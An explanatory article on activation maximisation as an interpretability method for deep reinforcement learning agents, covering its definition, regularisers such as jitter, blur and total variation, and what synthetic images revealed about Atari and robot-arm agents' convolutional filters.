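# Activation maximisation for deep reinforcement learning agents: how it works, what it has shown and where it fails

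## What is activation maximisation, and what can it be pointed at in a trained agent?

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network by searching for the input, usually an image, that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the resulting synthetic image and tries to work out what that part detects. Researchers developed the technique on networks that process handwritten digits and photographs. Since 2018 they have also applied it to deep reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to play a video game, fly a simulated drone or move a robot arm.

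### Agents that learn from pixels

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, here an image, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and the next observation. In Seaquest, an Atari game used throughout this literature, the observation comes from the screen. The player steers a submarine and earns rewards by shooting enemies and rescuing divers.

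Training aims at the largest possible return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with less weight on the distant ones:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) sets it to 0.99 for its robot-arm agents, so a reward delayed by 100 steps counts for about 37% of its full value.

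The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The value V(s) is the agent's expected return if it follows its policy from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Strictly, a state is the whole situation, whereas an observation is only the information the agent receives. For instance, a robot arm reaching for a target can block its camera's view of the target. Most of the papers on agents write s for both states and observations.

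Some algorithms learn Q and then take the action with the highest value. The best known is the deep Q-network (DQN). Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. The meaning of the network's outputs depends on which kind of algorithm is used.

### The standard Atari network

Most of the evidence on Atari agents concerns one network design. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) presents the Atari Zoo, a collection of agents trained with seven learning algorithms on 55 games. All of them use nearly the same version of this design.

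The Atari screen is a colour image of 210×160 pixels. Software turns each frame grey, shrinks it to 84×84 and stacks the four most recent frames, so each input to the network holds 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. Stacking the frames makes it possible to tell which way a ball is travelling.

The first three layers are convolutional. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across its input and produces a number at each position, which is high where the input matches the weights. These numbers form a map called the filter's channel, and each position in the map is a unit. The filters measure 8×8 in the first layer, 4×4 in the second and 3×3 in the third. A first-layer filter has weights for all four frames, 256 in total, so it can respond to blinking or movement as well as shape. The next layer is fully connected, meaning each unit takes input from every position in every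 channel. The last layer usually has one output for each action allowed in the game.

A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect the unit. It grows with depth, because a unit in the second layer draws on a block of first-layer units, each with its own patch of the screen. In the usual version of this network, the filters in the three convolutional layers move 4, 2 and 1 positions at a time, and the receptive fields are 8×8, 20×20 and 36×36 pixels. From the fully connected layer onwards, a unit's receptive field is the whole screen.

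A DQN agent outputs Q-values. DQN training clips each reward to the range −1 to 1, so a large reward and a small one can have the same value in training, as *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) explains. Q-values are therefore not forecasts of the game score.

An actor-critic agent has a policy (the actor) and an estimate of V (the critic), often in a single network with two sets of outputs. During training, the algorithm compares the return the agent obtained with the return the critic predicted. The difference is the advantage, and an action that did better than predicted becomes more probable. A2C and IMPALA, two of the algorithms in the Atari Zoo, work this way, and their networks have an extra output for V. The trained agent does not use that output to choose actions, but the output shares its earlier layers with the policy, so a hidden unit may feed both.

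Other agents differ more from this pattern. Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, has many outputs per action, which together approximate a probability distribution over returns, so its first output is a different quantity from a DQN agent's first output. The robot-arm agents of Dai and colleagues take one 64×64 colour image, and some also take the positions and speeds of the joints. They have two convolutional layers and, later in the network, a memory layer that carries information from earlier time steps. The current image alone does not determine the response of any unit after the memory layer.

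### The definition

Let x be an input and a(x) the response of the chosen part of the network. Activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - R(x) \,\big]$$

while the weights of the network stay fixed. Training holds the data still and changes the weights; here the weights stay put and the pixels change, usually by gradient ascent, which means many small steps in whatever direction raises the response. R(x) is a penalty, or regulariser, that counts against inputs with some unwanted property, such as very large values or pixel-level noise.

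Without some restriction the problem may have no answer at all. Take a first-layer unit before any nonlinearity. Its response, apart from a constant, is a weighted sum of pixels, a(x) = w·x, so doubling x doubles the response, and one can go on doubling for ever. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, the report that gave the method its name, therefore searched only among inputs of a fixed length, ‖x‖ = ρ. Under that constraint the solution for the first layer is

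$$x^* = \rho \, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

which is simply the filter itself, rescaled. Nobody needs an optimiser for that, because one can print the weights. The method becomes useful deeper in the network, where a unit's response passes through several nonlinear layers and no single grid of weights describes it.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, states the problem for a unit of an image classifier and includes neither a penalty nor a bound. In practice, the penalty or bound strongly affects how the image looks, so a published image is hard to interpret if the regulariser isn't reported.

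### Filters, hidden units and outputs

a(x) can be any number the network computes that has a gradient with respect to the pixels. In the standard Atari network, the choices are:

| Target | Part of the screen that can affect one unit | Meaning known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer filter | 8×8 pixels | None, but the weights are readable |
| Second-layer filter | 20×20 pixels | None |
| Third-layer filter | 36×36 pixels | None |
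| Fully connected unit | Whole screen | None |
| Action output | Whole screen | Q-value, or preference for an action |
| Value output (actor-critic agents) | Whole screen | Estimate of V |

For a convolutional filter, a(x) can also be either a single unit or the whole channel. Pixels outside a single unit's receptive field don't affect its activation, so only the penalty can change them from their starting values. Dai and colleagues maximised the average over the channel. Repeating the preferred pattern across the image raises this average, so repetition in the image is not evidence that the agent responds to repeated objects.

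Fully connected units are an intermediate case because they combine information from the entire screen, but training gives them no label. Such and colleagues synthesised inputs for these units in agents that play Freeway, a game about crossing lanes of traffic, and had to look at the resulting images to work out what, if anything, each unit represented.

The meaning of an output is already known, so the question is which images raise it. For a value output, the search looks for an image from which the network predicts high future reward. For a policy output, one can maximise either the probability of an action or its logit, the raw score from which the network computes the probabilities. These targets differ because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so an image can make "left" more probable by lowering the scores of "forward" and "right", even if it contains no evidence for left.

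### How it differs from a saliency map

A saliency map takes an existing observation and marks the parts that affect an output. In its simplest form, it is the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a small change in that pixel would change the output. Zahavy and colleagues overlaid such maps on frames from DQN agents. In one Seaquest frame, the map marked a diver, which the agent mistook for an enemy and shot at; in another frame, the map did not mark the diver. Other saliency methods cover or blur one patch of the observation at a time and measure how much the outputs change. Dai and colleagues subjectively judged maps of this kind the easiest to interpret for their robots.

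Activation maximisation can use the same gradient as a saliency map. A saliency map evaluates the gradient once, at a real frame, and displays it. Activation maximisation changes the image by a step along the gradient, evaluates the gradient again at the altered image, and repeats this until the starting image (often random noise) is no longer visible. If the response were a weighted sum of pixels with weights w, the two methods would agree, because the gradient would be w at every frame and the synthetic image would be w rescaled. They differ because the network is nonlinear, so what matters in one frame need not matter in another.

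A saliency map therefore describes only one situation. It can show that the network failed to detect the diver in this frame, but not what the network would do with a frame that nobody thought to test. Synthesising an image requires no test frame. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) draws this contrast between saliency methods and its own way of synthesising inputs. However, a synthetic image may show a situation that could never arise. One can avoid this by collecting the real observations, or patches of them, that excite a unit most.

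### Possible images, possible states and the agent's own experience

The network accepts any array of the right size, but hardly any of these arrays are pictures of a game. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, a single 84×84 frame has 2^56,448 possible versions. Such and colleagues note that the console's memory, only 1,024 bits, holds the full underlying state of an Atari game. The game can therefore produce at most 2^1,024 different frames, and presumably produces far fewer in play. The images that the environment can produce are called the state manifold, after the geometric idea of a thin surface in a very large space.

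The training distribution is narrower still. It consists of the observations the agent met while learning, so it depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the game. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, whereas in image classification someone assembles the data beforehand, and the mix of observations shifts as the agent's behaviour changes. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the paper that introduced DQN, lists this shift among the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

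Agents trained on Seaquest can visit very different parts of the game. In the Atari Zoo, every A2C run produced an agent that dived to the sea floor and shot until the oxygen ran out, while the agents that learned Q-values behaved in more varied ways. The DQN agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers. A frame with the submarine on the sea floor lies on the state manifold for both agents, but it was common in A2C's experience and probably rare in that DQN agent's training. Activation maximisation as defined above doesn't restrict x to the state manifold or to the states an agent often saw in training, since a(x) is as well defined for static as for a real frame.

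### From digits to agents

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in June 2009, using networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting points and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. With 20×20 patches the results no longer agreed, and they doubted that a simple picture could represent a higher-layer unit on larger images, though they were hopeful about convolutional networks. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to convolutional image classifiers and synthesised an image for a whole class. In September 2018 Luo, Green and colleagues, in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, applied it to actions instead of classes. They searched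 for the images that maximise the probability of "left", "forward" or "right" in a simulated drone that collects cubes. For a well-trained policy the image showed something blocking the view on the side towards which the drone would turn; for a barely trained one it was noise. The Atari Zoo paper, whose first version dates from December 2018, includes synthetic images for filters, fully connected units and outputs. In April 2019 Rupprecht and colleagues wrote that they could find no earlier use of activation maximisation on agents, although both 2018 papers had used it. Luo and colleagues had called their method "class visualization", which may be why a search for "activation maximisation" missed it.

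## How is the image computed?

Dai and colleagues printed the procedure they used on their robot-arm agents as short pseudocode. They keep only the part of the network up to the chosen layer, because later layers can't affect the response, and then proceed as follows:

1. Fill an image with noise by drawing every value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Enlarge or shrink the image by a random factor.
3. Shift it by a random number of pixels ("jitter").
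4. Blur it, so that each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood.
5. Run the image through the network and take the mean activation of the chosen channel.
6. Compute the gradient of that mean with respect to every pixel, divide the gradient by its length, multiply by 0.1 and add the result to the image.
7. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until there have been 20 rounds.

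To synthesise images for the value and policy outputs, Dai and colleagues set the joint readings and the memory to zero, so only the image changes.

### The gradient step

Step 6 does the actual climbing. If g is the gradient, the update is

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

If an image has two pixels, with values 0.50 and 0.95, and the gradient is (3, 4), the gradient's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the gradient by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by 0.1 gives a change of (0.06, 0.08). The pixels become 0.56 and 1.03, and step 7 then reduces the second to 1.

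Dividing the gradient by its magnitude means that a gradient of (0.003, 0.004) produces the same step as one of (3, 4). The same step size therefore works for a filter's activation and a value estimate, even though they can be on very different scales. However, the steps don't get shorter near a peak, so the image can overshoot it. The division also fails if the gradient is exactly zero, as it is for a rectified unit that is inactive everywhere in the image.

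The simpler version leaves out the division and multiplies the raw gradient by a learning rate. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses it. The user has to choose the learning rate and when to stop, and can only expect to find a local maximum. The search may stop before reaching even that. In *Feature Visualization*, a study of image classifiers, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that their images seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. A published image therefore shows the input the search had reached when it stopped, which may not be the x* in the definition of activation maximisation.

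### How far can 20 steps go?

Dai and colleagues' settings allow a rough check on how much of the image comes from the gradient. The calculation below is based on the pseudocode printed in their paper and is not one of the paper's findings.

The robot's camera image has 3 × 64 × 64 = 12,288 values. Each gradient step has length 0.1, and cutting values back to the range 0 to 1 can only shorten it. Twenty steps therefore add up to a length of at most 2.0. A value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the typical distance between the starting noise and a plain mid-grey image is

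$$\sqrt{12{,}288 / 12} = \sqrt{1024} = 32$$

The gradient steps can cover at most a sixteenth of that distance, so on their own they would leave an image that still looks like static. The published images have recognisable patterns. The blur must therefore remove most of the noise, perhaps with some added smoothing from resizing, and so the regulariser shapes much of the picture.

The description of the method gives no width for the blur. If its standard deviation were one pixel, twenty blurs would reduce the length of the noise from 32 to about 2, which equals the summed lengths of all the gradient steps. The blur would also weaken fine patterns more than broad ones. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels would keep only 29% of their contrast at each blur, so after 20 equal steps towards such stripes, the image would hold about 1.4 steps' worth. Stripes that repeat every 32 pixels would keep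 98% at each blur, and the image would hold nearly 17 steps' worth. The finished image would therefore mostly show broad shapes, even if the unit responded equally well to fine ones.

The same arithmetic suggests that the pseudocode omits part of the method. A change of length 2.0, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 0.018, which is less than 2% of the range from black to white. But Dai and colleagues describe some of their images as dominated by red and one as almost black, and a black image is at a distance of about 55 from mid-grey. They may have stretched the contrast for display, or the scaling and shifting may have brought in black from outside the frame.

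### What each regulariser suppresses

The clamp in step 7 stops the search from raising the activation simply by increasing the image's brightness or contrast, but many pixels can still end up at the two extremes. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, saw this when they used only a hard limit, and added a penalty that grows steeply for large values.

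Jitter suppresses patterns that excite the unit only when they sit on exactly the right pixels. Random scaling does the same for patterns that work at only one exact size. Mahendran and Vedaldi build jitter into the quantity they optimise. In the notation used for the definition, they look for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, \mathbb{E}_\tau\, a(\text{shift}(x, \tau)) - R(x) \,\big]$$

where τ is a random shift and 𝔼 denotes the average over shifts. At each step the program draws one shift, shows the network a shifted copy and updates the original, which stays where it was. In the pseudocode of Dai and colleagues, the shifted image replaces the original. Their shifts accumulate over the 20 rounds, as do the blurs and the changes of scale.

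Olah and colleagues point out that blurring an image is equivalent to penalising each of its spatial frequencies, with a heavier penalty on the higher ones. Real edges contain high frequencies too, so blur weakens them along with the noise. This matters for games such as Pong, where the ball is only a pixel or two across at 84×84. A blur wide enough to remove pixel noise also smears out the ball.

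Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Apart from a scaling constant, Mahendran and Vedaldi define it as

$$TV_\beta(x) = \sum_{u,v,k} \Big[ (x_{v,u+1,k} - x_{v,u,k})^2 + (x_{v+1,u,k} - x_{v,u,k})^2 \Big]^{\beta/2}$$

where v is the row, u the column and k the colour channel. Consider a single row of pixels that goes from black (0) to white (1). With β = 1, one sharp jump costs 1, and a gradual change in ten equal steps costs 10 × 0.1 = 1 as well. A row that flips between black and white ten times costs 10. The penalty therefore discourages noise without favouring a soft edge over a sharp one. With β = 2 the sharp jump still costs 1, but the gradual change costs only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the penalty favours soft edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi nevertheless used β = 2 by default, because β = 1 left isolated spikes in their images.

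An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of all the pixels. It pulls each pixel towards zero with the same force however small its value, so any pixel that contributes too little to the activation ends up at exactly zero. In a greyscale game frame zero is black, so the pixels that remain visible show which part of the screen affects the unit.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) compared several regularisers on an image classifier in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Blur made the images easier to recognise but removed sharp edges, which total variation kept. Jitter gave crisp images, but with unnatural colours and repeated fragments that didn't form a whole. Total variation alone worked fairly well, and adding jitter didn't visibly improve it. Blur worked as well as total variation when they combined it with jitter and reduced the blur's width during optimisation. They judged the images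 by eye, which is a reasonable way to test whether an image is recognisable but can't show whether it accurately represents what the unit responds to.

### Grid patterns from strided convolutions

Even with scaling, jitter and blur, Dai and colleagues could not completely remove fine repeating patterns, which they attribute to strided convolutions. A strided convolution moves its filter more than one position at a time to shrink the image as it passes through the network.

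The checkerboard patterns come from the gradient, as *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains. When the gradient passes back through a convolutional layer, each unit spreads its share over the block of pixels it took as input, and the shares add up where blocks overlap. With a 3×3 filter that moves 2 pixels at a time, every second pixel along a row lies in two blocks and the others lie in one. In two dimensions, some pixels lie in four blocks and some in only one, so the gradient can be four times as strong at one pixel as at a nearby one because of the overlap alone.

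The standard Atari network avoids this uneven overlap. Its filters are 8, 4 and 3 wide and move 4, 2 and 1 positions, so the width is always a multiple of the stride. Away from the borders, every pixel lies in exactly four first-layer blocks. But Odena and colleagues note that even overlap can leave similar patterns. This can happen in the Atari network because a first-layer filter multiplies pixels four apart by the same weights, but direct neighbours by different ones. If the target is the mean of a first-layer channel before any nonlinearity, the gradient is one 4×4 tile repeated across the screen, regardless of the image. For channels in the second and third layers, where the strides multiply to 8, the gradient tends to repeat every 8 pixels.

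Jitter helps because the tile falls on different pixels at each step, so its light and dark spots partly cancel. Odena and colleagues demonstrated this with DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever a classifier detects in a picture. The artefacts were severe when the network was applied at the same position at every step, and milder when the position changed. In the pseudocode of Dai and colleagues, the gradient step comes after the blur, so the last step is not smoothed. That may be one reason some of the pattern survived.

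Olah and colleagues tried another remedy, which they call preconditioning. They describe the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, and rescale the waves so that fine ones grow more slowly. This doesn't change which image best satisfies the objective, but the search takes a different route and may end at a different local maximum. They could not tell whether the method was only faster or also acted as a regulariser.

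The network does respond strongly to these patterns, so they are not errors in the calculation. Olah and colleagues think they are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. A regulariser that removes the patterns hides part of what activates the unit, to show the part that a person is more likely to understand.

### The recipe for Atari agents

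Such and colleagues connected the Atari Zoo to Lucid, the software library that Olah and colleagues released with their work on classifiers, and applied it to trained DQN and Rainbow agents. The search starts with four 84×84 frames of random noise and changes all four together. For most images the only regulariser was jitter of a few pixels. For some they added total variation to smooth the result and L1 to blacken pixels that contributed nothing.

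The settings vary a great deal between papers:

| Work | Network | Steps | Regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | Image classifiers | 300 | Limits on pixel values, total variation, jitter |
| Olah and colleagues | Image classifier | 2,560 | Jitter, scaling, rotation, rescaled waves |
| Such and colleagues | Atari agents | Not given in the supplement | Jitter, sometimes total variation and L1 |
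| Dai and colleagues | Robot-arm agents | 20 | Limits on pixel values, scaling, jitter, blur |

Such and colleagues tuned the penalties by hand to improve the quality of their third-layer images in Seaquest. They had no obvious alternative, since nobody knows in advance what the right image looks like, but this tuning meant that a person's idea of a good picture influenced the result. If one agent's images look more orderly than another's, that is evidence about the agents only if both had the same settings.

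### Reading four frames as a film

The Atari agents in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) still take four 84×84 frames as input. For such an agent, activation maximisation produces four pictures, ordered from the oldest frame to the newest.

If a filter has positive weights in the newest frame and equal negative weights at the same place in the frame before, the synthetic stack will be white there in the newest frame and black in the previous one. Viewing the frames in order shows that the filter responds to something appearing. Someone who saw only the newest frame would conclude that it detects brightness, and averaging the two frames would give grey. Such and colleagues found objects that blink from frame to frame in the synthetic stack for one unit of a Rainbow agent, which no single frame could have shown.

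For the Atari Zoo's IMPALA agents, a stack of frames spans roughly a fifth of a second, because the agents repeat each action for four screen frames and the console draws about 60 frames a second.

The older frames need more caution. In agents trained by gradient descent, Such and colleagues found that first-layer weights are usually smaller for past frames than for the present one. The gradient is therefore weaker in the older frames, so the search changes them less, and more of what appears in them comes from the starting noise and the regulariser.

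The standard regularisers also do not make the film coherent. In the total variation formula, k indexes colour channels, or frames when the input is a stack. The formula compares only neighbouring pixels within a frame, so it does not penalise an object that vanishes or jumps across the screen between frames. Jitter has to move all four frames by the same amount, since separate shifts would add movement that the network might respond to.

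### Why rotation and scaling suit photographs better

For classifiers trained on photographs, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees at each step. Photographs are taken from slightly different angles and distances, so a classifier has to recognise a dog that is a little tilted or a little larger. Requiring the synthetic image to still produce a high activation after the same changes therefore rules out few patterns that matter for photographs.

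A game screen doesn't vary in this way. The view never tilts, and in most Atari games an object has only one size or a few. A rotation of 5 degrees makes a horizontal line rise by about 7 pixels across an 84-pixel screen, which is almost the full width of a first-layer filter. The water surface in Seaquest never slopes. If a unit responds only to level lines, random rotation makes the pattern it detects score lower. Scaling causes the same problem for a unit tuned to an object of fixed size, though a change of 5% moves the edge of the screen by only about 2 pixels.

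Shifts can also be a problem, because position often matters in a game and a shift of 16 pixels is nearly a fifth of the width of an Atari frame. Such and colleagues found a first-layer filter in a Rainbow agent that always responded most strongly at the same place on the Seaquest screen, and suggested that later layers may use it as a landmark. Units from the fully connected layer onwards can depend on exact positions anywhere on the screen, so even a few pixels of jitter may blur what they detect.

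This argument rests on geometry, and I know of no direct comparison on agents that settles it.

The robot-arm agents also have a fixed camera. When Dai and colleagues moved it 20 cm sideways, the success rate of their agents for the Fetch robot fell from at least 98% to at most 15%. A jitter of a few pixels is a much smaller change, but the result shows that these agents had not learned to ignore where things appear in the image.

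## What does it show about an agent's convolutional filters?

The main evidence on an agent's convolutional filters comes from two studies, one on Atari agents and one on simulated robot arms. In both, first-layer images look like edge detectors, while images from later layers look more like things in the environment, such as blinking objects in Seaquest or the red ball a robot has to reach.

### Atari agents

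Such and colleagues took the DQN and Rainbow agents for their synthetic images from Dopamine, an earlier public release that contained only fully trained models, so there are no images from earlier in training. They show one run per algorithm and take the first few units of each layer in order:

| Game | Layer | Units shown per agent | What the images resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | First convolutional | 3 | Edges |
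| Seaquest | Third convolutional | 4 | Objects, combinations of objects, blinking |
| Pong | Third convolutional | 4 | Vertical lines, small ball-like spots |
| Freeway | Fully connected | 3 | Traffic lanes, in one Rainbow unit |

They took the units in order, so they did not select the clearest images within a layer. But the sample is small. The usual version of this network has 32 filters in the first layer, 64 in the third and 512 fully connected units, so the images cover about a tenth of the first layer, a sixteenth of the third and less than 1% of the fully connected layer.

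The synthetic image for one Rainbow filter contains blinking objects, suggesting that the filter detects blinking, and patches from real frames supported that reading. A blinking detector would be useful in Seaquest, where the oxygen meter blinks when oxygen is running low. Such and colleagues found other third-layer images unclear without further investigation. They had tuned the regularisation by hand and expected that more work on it might improve the images.

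In Pong, the DQN and Rainbow images look alike. Their lines resemble the game's paddles, which are vertical bars, and their spots resemble its ball, which is a small square. Such and colleagues suggest the resemblance to balls but call for more work before anyone relies on appearances like these. Total variation and L1 penalties together push an image towards a few plain shapes on a black background, and a Pong screen is also a few plain shapes on a plain background. Part of the resemblance may therefore come from these penalties wherever Such and colleagues used them.

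The Freeway result is one unit out of six. Its image appears to contain the lanes of the road, which suggests that the unit responds to something the player has to deal with. But the lane markings look the same in every frame, so a unit that detected only the markings would always give the same response and provide later layers with no information about the current situation. If the unit is useful to the agent, it probably responds to the traffic in the lanes, but the synthetic image doesn't establish that.

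Rupprecht and colleagues, however, obtained only poor images from a DQN agent, even with similar regularisers, and concluded that the features such agents learn are too simple for the method.

### Robot arms with and without domain randomisation

Dai and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated robot arm to a red ball, to find out how domain randomisation changes what an agent learns. Domain randomisation means varying the simulator at random during training, in the hope that the agent will then cope with the real world. Here, the colours and textures of the robot, table, floor and background changed at every time step, but the ball always looked the same.

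The experiments used two robots. The Fetch arm reaches for a ball within a 21 × 31 cm area of a table, and the agent chooses how far to move the gripper in each of three directions. The Jaco arm reaches for a ball anywhere in a cube with 40 cm sides, and the agent sets the speeds of six joints, which is harder. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it comes within 10 cm of the ball's centre and nothing otherwise. Agents without joint readings had to find the arm in the camera image.

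Dai and colleagues trained agents in eight conditions, covering every combination of two robots, randomisation on or off, and joint readings on or off. They trained five agents in each condition, starting from different random weights, for a total of 40. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits the gain from a single large change to the policy. Training lasted up to 5,000 rounds of 4,096 time steps, or about 20 million steps.

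The network is based on one that Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) trained on a simulated Jaco arm in *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*. Its first layer has 16 filters of 8×8 pixels that move 4 pixels at a time, and its second has 32 filters of 5×5 positions that move 2 positions at a time. A second-layer unit therefore has a receptive field of 24×24 pixels in a 64×64 image.

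Dai and colleagues report the following differences between the synthetic images:

- Without randomisation, the images in both layers are simpler and more colourful. Many of the Fetch agents' second-layer images are red, like the ball.
- With randomisation, the first-layer images look more like edges and have higher contrast. The second-layer images resemble the red ball surrounded by blue-green.
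- The Jaco agents' second-layer images contain colour gradients even without randomisation, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the harder task.

A plausible explanation for the ringed ball is that a randomly coloured table can also be red, so the agent needs to find a red region that differs from its surroundings.

The blue-green ring may mean only that red in the surroundings lowers the unit's response, not that the agent looks for blue-green surroundings. Suppose a unit compares the amount of red at the centre of its receptive field with the amount of red around it, and ignores green and blue. The search starts from mid-grey, which has red, green and blue values of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Raising red at the centre can produce a pale red, (1, 0.5, 0.5), and lowering red around the centre can produce a dark blue-green, (0, 0.5, 0.5). Dai and colleagues also doubt that the ring is a response to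 a particular background, because the Jaco simulator has a green floor but the same kind of image appeared for Fetch.

Their behavioural tests partly fit this account. They placed a red cube, as wide as the ball, in the scene. Among agents with joint readings, those trained without randomisation reached the ball in only 24% of tests with Fetch and 26% with Jaco, compared with 96% and 97% for those trained with randomisation. For the Jaco agents trained without randomisation, a yellow ball, which contains red light, reduced success to 45%, while a blue ball reduced it only to 91%. These agents seem to search mainly for red, as the simpler images suggest.

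However, the Jaco agent trained with randomisation and joint readings is an exception. Some of its second-layer images show no particular pattern, and several of its first-layer filters look "dead", although one of these, whose image is almost black, turned out to matter when Dai and colleagues switched it off. Yet agents trained in this condition were among the least affected by the red cube. An agent can therefore cope with distractors without having a ringed red ball in its second-layer images.

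The images also come from only a few agents, because Dai and colleagues visualised just the best of the five in each condition. That leaves four pairs of agents for comparing, by eye, training with and without randomisation. In one condition the best agent was clearly not typical. With the simulator's standard colours, the Jaco agents trained with randomisation but without joint readings reached the ball in 65% of tests on average, while the best one reached it in about 80%. The images don't show whether the other four had learned similar filters. Dai and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2022, but the agents date from the original work.

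### Why the weights are a better guide to the first layer

*Visualizing Weights*, an article on vision networks, points out that researchers often show first-layer weights as pictures, because these weights connect directly to pixels, but rarely look at the weights of later layers. A first-layer filter in an Atari agent becomes four small pictures, one for each frame, and one in a robot-arm agent becomes a single small colour picture.

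Activation maximisation can add little to these pictures. A first-layer unit is linear before its activation function, so if the input's norm is fixed, as in Erhan and colleagues' method, the search only returns a rescaled copy of the filter. The usual activation function, a rectifier, sets negative responses to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the same input still produces the largest response.

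Other restrictions on the input can make the image less informative than the weights. Suppose each pixel has to stay between 0 and 1, and three pixels have weights of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The response is highest when the pixels are 1, 1 and 0, so the first two are equally white even though one has nine times the weight of the other. If the search reaches this maximum, the image shows only the sign of each weight.

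Maximising the average over a channel, as Dai and colleagues did, complicates the image further. Their first-layer filters are 8 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so along a row, each pixel away from the border falls under the left half of one copy of the filter and the right half of another. If the filter is a simple edge detector, with weights of +1 throughout the left half and −1 throughout the right half, the two contributions to the average response before the rectifier cancel at every pixel. The gradient is then zero, even though the filter has an obvious structure. After the rectifier, copies with negative responses don't contribute, so the search can strengthen the copies that already respond, but which copies those are depends on the random starting image.

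Such and colleagues printed first-layer weights for all seven algorithms, not only DQN and Rainbow, and placed random filters beside them for comparison. The plots agree with the synthetic images that edge-like filters sometimes arise in agents trained by gradient descent. They also show several things that the synthetic images do not:

- The edges are never as crisp as those in networks trained on photographs, perhaps because Atari screens are visually simpler.
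- In Venture, a game in which DQN and A2C often fail to learn, the filters of those agents look closer to random.
- Agents trained by evolutionary algorithms, which alter weights at random and keep the versions that score well, have less regular filters even when they play competitively.

The last result means that an irregular filter is not a sign of a poor agent. The comparison with random filters is also useful because it provides a baseline with no learned structure. Neither study reports synthetic images for an untrained network, which would show how much of the apparent structure comes from the optimisation and the regulariser.

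Researchers can also compare weights across many games without anyone judging pictures. For DQN, Such and colleagues divided the average size of the first-layer weights on the three older frames by the average size of those on the newest frame. A high ratio suggests that the agent makes more use of the past. They ranked the games by this ratio and compared the ranking with earlier research, which had used a different measure to identify eight games in which DQN relies on memory. Six of those eight were among the top twelve of the 49 games common to both studies. A random ranking would put about two of them there.

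### Measuring the structure of a filter

Dai and colleagues found printed weights hard to compare by eye, so they developed a measure of how much spatial structure a filter has. The Fourier transform describes the filter W as a sum of waves, each with a horizontal frequency u and a vertical frequency v. Squaring the strength of each wave and dividing by the total gives numbers that add up to one:

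$$p_{u,v} = \frac{|\hat W_{u,v}|^2}{\sum_{u',v'} |\hat W_{u',v'}|^2}$$

The spectral entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{u,v} p_{u,v} \log p_{u,v}$$

The entropy is low when a few waves account for most of the filter and high when the strength is spread evenly over many. For an 8×8 filter, the maximum is log 64, or about 4.16. The edge detector described above, half positive and half negative, has an entropy of about 1.1. Random weights come close to the maximum.

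Like noise, a filter with a single non-zero weight has high entropy, because a sharp dot contains waves of every frequency in equal strength. Such a filter detects one exact pixel, so high entropy doesn't prove that a filter has learned nothing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the measure.

They applied the measure to all 40 agents, 20 trained with randomisation and 20 without. They also compared the size of the weights by summing their absolute values in each filter. To compare distributions, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

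| Property of the filters | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | 0.251 | 0.044 |
| Size of the weights | 0.072 | 0.285 |

In the first layer, randomisation lowers the entropy. The value of 0.251 means that, at some entropy cut-off, the share of filters below it is 25 percentage points higher with randomisation. This agrees with the more edge-like synthetic images. It is stronger evidence than the images because it covers every agent and doesn't rely on visual judgement.

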